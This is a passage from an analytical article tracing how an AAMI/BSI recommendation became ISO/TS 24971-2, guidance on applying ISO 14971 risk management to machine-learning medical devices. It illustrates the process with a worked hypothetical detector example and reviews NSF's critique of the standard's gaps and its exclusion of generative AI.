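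On general-purpose models, N93 is more helpful than BS 30440. IMDRF accepts that a manufacturer may lack information about a model it has bought in. It advises the manufacturer to work out how the missing information could affect safety, check the supplier's version history and schedule of updates, and add controls such as human oversight. For generative models, it says the manufacturer should also watch for unexpected behaviour over time. A company that did all this but still couldn't explain the model's origin would probably not comply with BS 30440.

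The public consultation on N93 ran from 11 April to 11 July (IMDRF, 2026). The group's web page still listed the framework as a work item in late August, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The draft's references include the 34971 guidance, which grew out of an aside in the 2019 paper rather than one of its five recommendations. The 2019 paper itself and BS 30440 are not in the references.

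## How did a passing suggestion become international guidance on risk?

In two sentences at the end of a section on validation, Rowley and colleagues wrote that new guidance could help AI developers through the risk management process for medical devices, and that it could take the form of a supplement to ISO 14971. The idea was not among the paper's five recommendations. Even the section on risk management led to a different recommendation, to map existing standards.

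AAMI and BSI made the suggestion a formal recommendation in 2020. AAMI published the guidance in 2022, and ISO published an international version in June 2026. No other proposal in the 2019 paper has such a clear record of what happened next.

### The 2020 paper

AAMI and BSI held two more workshops for the 2020 paper in 2019, in London and in Arlington, Virginia. In the paper, they argue that regulators can generally treat rules-based systems like ordinary software, so they concentrate on the two kinds that learn from data, locked models and continuous learning systems. They find three differences between these systems and traditional devices: the systems learn, can act with some autonomy and are hard to explain. These differences nearly match the 2019 paper's list of new challenges.

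Three of the seven recommendations carry over from 2019 in some form: shared terminology, the mapping of standards, and guidance on validation. The task force and the communications plan are gone. The new proposals are an AI working group at IMDRF, guidance on data quality, common criteria for deploying AI in health systems, and, listed sixth, guidance on applying ISO 14971 to AI.

The reasoning behind the sixth recommendation shaped what followed. AAMI and BSI thought that developers could keep the same process for analysing, evaluating and controlling risk, but that they needed help to see new ways a device might fail. For instance, greater autonomy removes safeguards that relied on a person stepping in.

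The second paper is also more precise about "supervised" learning. In 2019 Rowley and colleagues described machine learning as computers learning "without being directly supervised", and elsewhere used "supervision" to mean oversight of a product after release. AAMI and BSI explain that supervised learning means training on labelled examples, such as X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and doesn't mean a person is watching the software. A hospital manager who took the term literally could believe a product had a safeguard it lacked.

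Their note on "validation" is less successful. They say data scientists use the word to mean checking that data is correct and adequate, but data scientists more often use it to mean tuning a model on data held back from training, a usage IMDRF later warned against.

### From a quick report to an ISO document

AAMI then launched an AI committee, with members from BSI, FDA and machine learning developers, to carry out the work proposed in the 2020 paper. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that a matching BSI committee would help draft the risk guidance. In the end, BSI gave its share of the work to its existing subcommittee on risk analysis for medical devices.

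BSI invited public comments on a draft until 8 August 2021. Turpin expected the final version late that year, according to BSI's *Consultation on new guidelines for the application of ISO 14971*, but BSI did not publish it until May 2023.

AAMI published guidance sooner by using a less formal type of document. Its 2022 publication, CR34971, is a consensus report, the format it later used for its guidance on cyber security. According to TechNation, another trade magazine, such reports draw on a select group of experts. A small task force wrote CR34971, BSI's risk specialists reviewed it, and AAMI's full committee then approved it. The push for speed came partly from FDA, which had asked AAMI for a consensus report because standards and technical reports were taking too long, according to Al-Faruque (2023) in *Stakeholders not working together to develop AI standards, expert laments*.

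FDA recognised CR34971 around the start of 2023, the first time it had recognised a document focused on AI. The official notice, FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2023), came out on 2 August, after AAMI had published a successor to CR34971.

The successor, TIR34971, is a technical information report dated 14 March 2023. A report of this type is still guidance, but AAMI circulates it for comment and its committee votes on it. BSI published the joint text on 31 May as a British Standard, BS/AAMI 34971, though it is less strict than that label suggests. The foreword to BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) tells users not to quote the document as if it were a specification, because it contains only guidance and recommendations.

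AAMI (2023) said that the technical content was the same as in the consensus report but that the new designations, which took an extra year of procedure, "carry more weight".

AAMI and BSI next took the text to ISO and IEC. ISO registered a committee draft on 5 January 2024. National members voted on one draft between August and November 2025 and on a revised one between February and May 2026. ISO (2026) published the result, ISO/TS 24971-2, on 17 June. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or its members can't yet agree on a full international standard. Like its predecessors, ISO/TS 24971-2 adds no requirements to ISO 14971.

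### Credit for the idea

The later documents acknowledge the 2020 paper. In the introduction to their 2023 guide, BSI and AAMI call the need for this guidance "one of the key findings" of that paper. BSI's *Medical devices*, a notice inviting comments on the proposal to ISO and IEC, gives the same finding as a reason for the work. In the revised draft, ISO (2026) credits "an AAMI-BSI document" with identifying the three differences and writes that TIR34971 "provided valuable input".

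The 2019 paper was probably a direct source for these passages, although the documents credit only its successor. Rowley and colleagues wrote that existing standards and their supporting guidance "provide the basis for risk management" for all regulated medical software. That sentence reappears, nearly unchanged, in the 2023 guide and in the proposal to ISO. In 2021 Turpin, who worked on both papers, also described the special features of AI in terms very close to those of the 2019 paper.

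BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) describes ISO and IEC guidance as the ambition "all along". Turpin had certainly announced that aim by 2021. Rowley and colleagues had also wanted this sequence from their task force, with a quick text first and an international one later.

### Why it took seven years

The ISO document came almost seven and a half years after the first paper and six years after the formal recommendation. Pat Baird of Philips co-wrote the 2020 paper, co-chaired AAMI's AI committee and helped draft the consensus report. He explained the delay to Al-Faruque by saying that standards writers are usually volunteers with full-time jobs and that some groups meet only every few months. He also complained that many organisations were working on AI standards and "almost no one is talking to each other". The Consumer Technology Association,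 an American trade body, works much faster because its groups meet every few weeks, but its medical device standards apply only in the United States.

In Informa Pharma Intelligence's *QUOTED. 3 December 2019. Pat Baird* (2019), Baird predicted that good practice would change within three to five years. He therefore wanted to "get a snapshot of today and get it published quick", and the consensus report was more or less that snapshot.

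His account explains the slow drafting better than the later delays. A usable text existed by 2022, but ISO still took almost two and a half years to get from a committee draft to publication. Two twelve-week votes took up part of that time. International agreement helps a company that sells in many countries, but this text dates largely from 2021, before large language models were widely used.

### How the guidance works

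ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. General AI standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which ISO considers suitable for managing an organisation's risks. A medical device maker therefore can't simply reuse a risk assessment written for other kinds of AI.

The guidance goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and adds considerations specific to machine learning. To identify these, the AAMI task force reviewed published failures of machine learning in several industries. According to TechNation, the consensus report sorts safety considerations into five areas: data management, bias, data storage and security, overtrust, and adaptive systems.

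One well-known failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The 2020 paper mistakenly puts the snow behind the huskies, while the 2023 guide correctly puts it behind the wolves. The 2020 paper also mentions a medical case, in which Stanford researchers found that a tool for detecting skin cancer treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy.

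The hypothetical detector from earlier, whose sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% as it learned in use, shows how the process works. The entries below are illustrative and don't come from the guidance.

| Step | Entry for the detector |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Help doctors find a disease in patients referred with symptoms |
| Hazard | A wrong "clear" result |
| Sequence of events | Doctors correct false alarms but rarely hear of missed cases. The system learns from the corrections and flags fewer patients. Nobody tests sensitivity before the change takes effect. |
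| Hazardous situation | A doctor relies on a wrong "clear" result for a sick patient |
| Harm | Treatment starts late and the disease gets worse |
| Risk control | Block any update that lowers sensitivity, and keep the previous version ready to restore |
| Monitoring | Re-examine a sample of the patients whom the detector cleared |

The manufacturer then has to estimate the risk. Suppose one missed case in ten leads to serious harm, and the follow-up test after a false alarm seriously harms one healthy person in a hundred. The outcome depends heavily on who uses the detector.

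| Serious harms per 1,000 patients | Referral clinic (20% sick), before | Referral clinic, after | Screening (1% sick), before | Screening, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From missed cases | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| From follow-up of false alarms | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The same update makes the detector more dangerous in the clinic but safer in the screening programme. Under these assumptions, it increases harm when more than about 5% of patients are sick. A risk analysis therefore starts with the intended use, and a simple rule such as "never let sensitivity fall" could block an update that would help people. A manufacturer that had set its limit at three serious harms per 1,000 patients would reject the update for the clinic. The machine-learning guidance, like ISO 14971, leaves the choice of limit to the manufacturer.

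ISO 14971 ranks safe design first among risk controls, protective measures second and information for users last. For the detector, the safest design would be a locked model that the manufacturer retrains and tests before release. An automatic check on updates is a protective measure. Telling doctors about the lower sensitivity comes last, and automation bias makes it even less effective. The manufacturer must also check that a control doesn't create a new risk. For example, restoring an old version could cause errors if the hospital has since replaced its scanner.

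### What the international version adds

NSF, a testing and certification organisation that also advises device makers, considers the expanded hazard table the most useful part of the ISO document (*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion*, 2026). The table has 15 rows and runs from hazards to possible controls, much like the detector's entries above. It covers problems such as overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new patients.

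ISO also distinguishes three things a manufacturer may do after release: improve the concept, retrain the model, or let it learn continuously. Improving the concept presumably means revisiting the choice of model or its acceptance criteria. In the revised draft, ISO describes retraining as planned work with collected patient data, and continuous learning as an adjustment with each new patient's data. It uses "continuous learning" throughout, which avoids the ambiguity of "adaptive".

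The 2023 guide classified autonomy using categories adapted from IMDRF's for medical software. The ISO document instead uses six levels, which NSF describes as running from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5. That pairing is a little odd, because the invented detector learns continuously but leaves every decision to a doctor. A scale of autonomy would place it fairly low, even though its learning is the main source of danger.

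ISO's members changed how they described human oversight. In the first draft, ISO (2025) wrote that devices could carry out treatment steps with little or no direct user action, "but only with human oversight". In the revised draft, they called oversight "critical for their safe application". This wording is softer and better fits a scale that ends in full autonomy.

The revised draft also explains more fully why manufacturers should set a model's acceptance criteria before development. If they wait, the test results could influence the criteria. The detector's maker, for instance, might see accuracy rise to 92% and only then choose accuracy as the criterion.

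ISO wants the risk team to include people who understand the clinical workflow, as well as specialists in machine learning, computing and usability. Baird had explained why in 2022, when he told TechNation that in many of the failures his task force reviewed, "the development team had data, they didn't have knowledge".

### What it leaves to the manufacturer

NSF praises the decision to keep the existing process, since companies can use the document without rebuilding their quality systems. It mainly criticizes ISO for naming problems but rarely saying how to measure them or what level is unacceptable. A manufacturer should now define in its risk plan what triggers retraining, how often it checks for drift and when it will go back to an earlier version, but it has to find the numbers elsewhere.

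Those numbers can be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, the detector's manufacturer would need about 200 confirmed sick patients from before the update and 200 from after it. In a screening programme where 1% of people are sick, that means following up about 20,000 people for each version. A comparison on this scale is not feasible for a system that changes with every patient, so the manufacturer would have to rely on a fixed test set or on limits to how much the model can change.

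NSF concedes that a technical specification may not be the place for thresholds, and it's hard to see how ISO could have set them, because a miss rate that is tolerable for a mild skin condition would be unacceptable for sepsis. ISO could still have shown how to calculate a sample size or choose a limit for drift. NSF is paid to advise manufacturers, so it has some interest in stressing how much work remains, but its examples are specific and fair.

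The other criticism concerns scope. ISO (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this self-contradictory on a strict reading, because such models meet the document's definition of machine learning. That goes too far, since a document can define a broad class and then exclude part of it. NSF's stronger objection is that the boundary is unclear. A company might use a language model only to sort reports into "urgent" and "not urgent", or a generative model only to remove noise from a scan. Each company will have to decide whether the guidance applies and justify its decision in its risk file.

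The 2023 guide has no such exclusion, probably because its drafters weren't thinking about these models in 2021. In this respect the international document covers less than the guide it was based on. NSF estimates that the international document suits most machine-learning devices now on the market, which give a limited range of outputs that somebody can check against a correct answer. Makers of generative devices can still use the hazard table, but they have no equivalent ISO guidance on the risks specific to their products.
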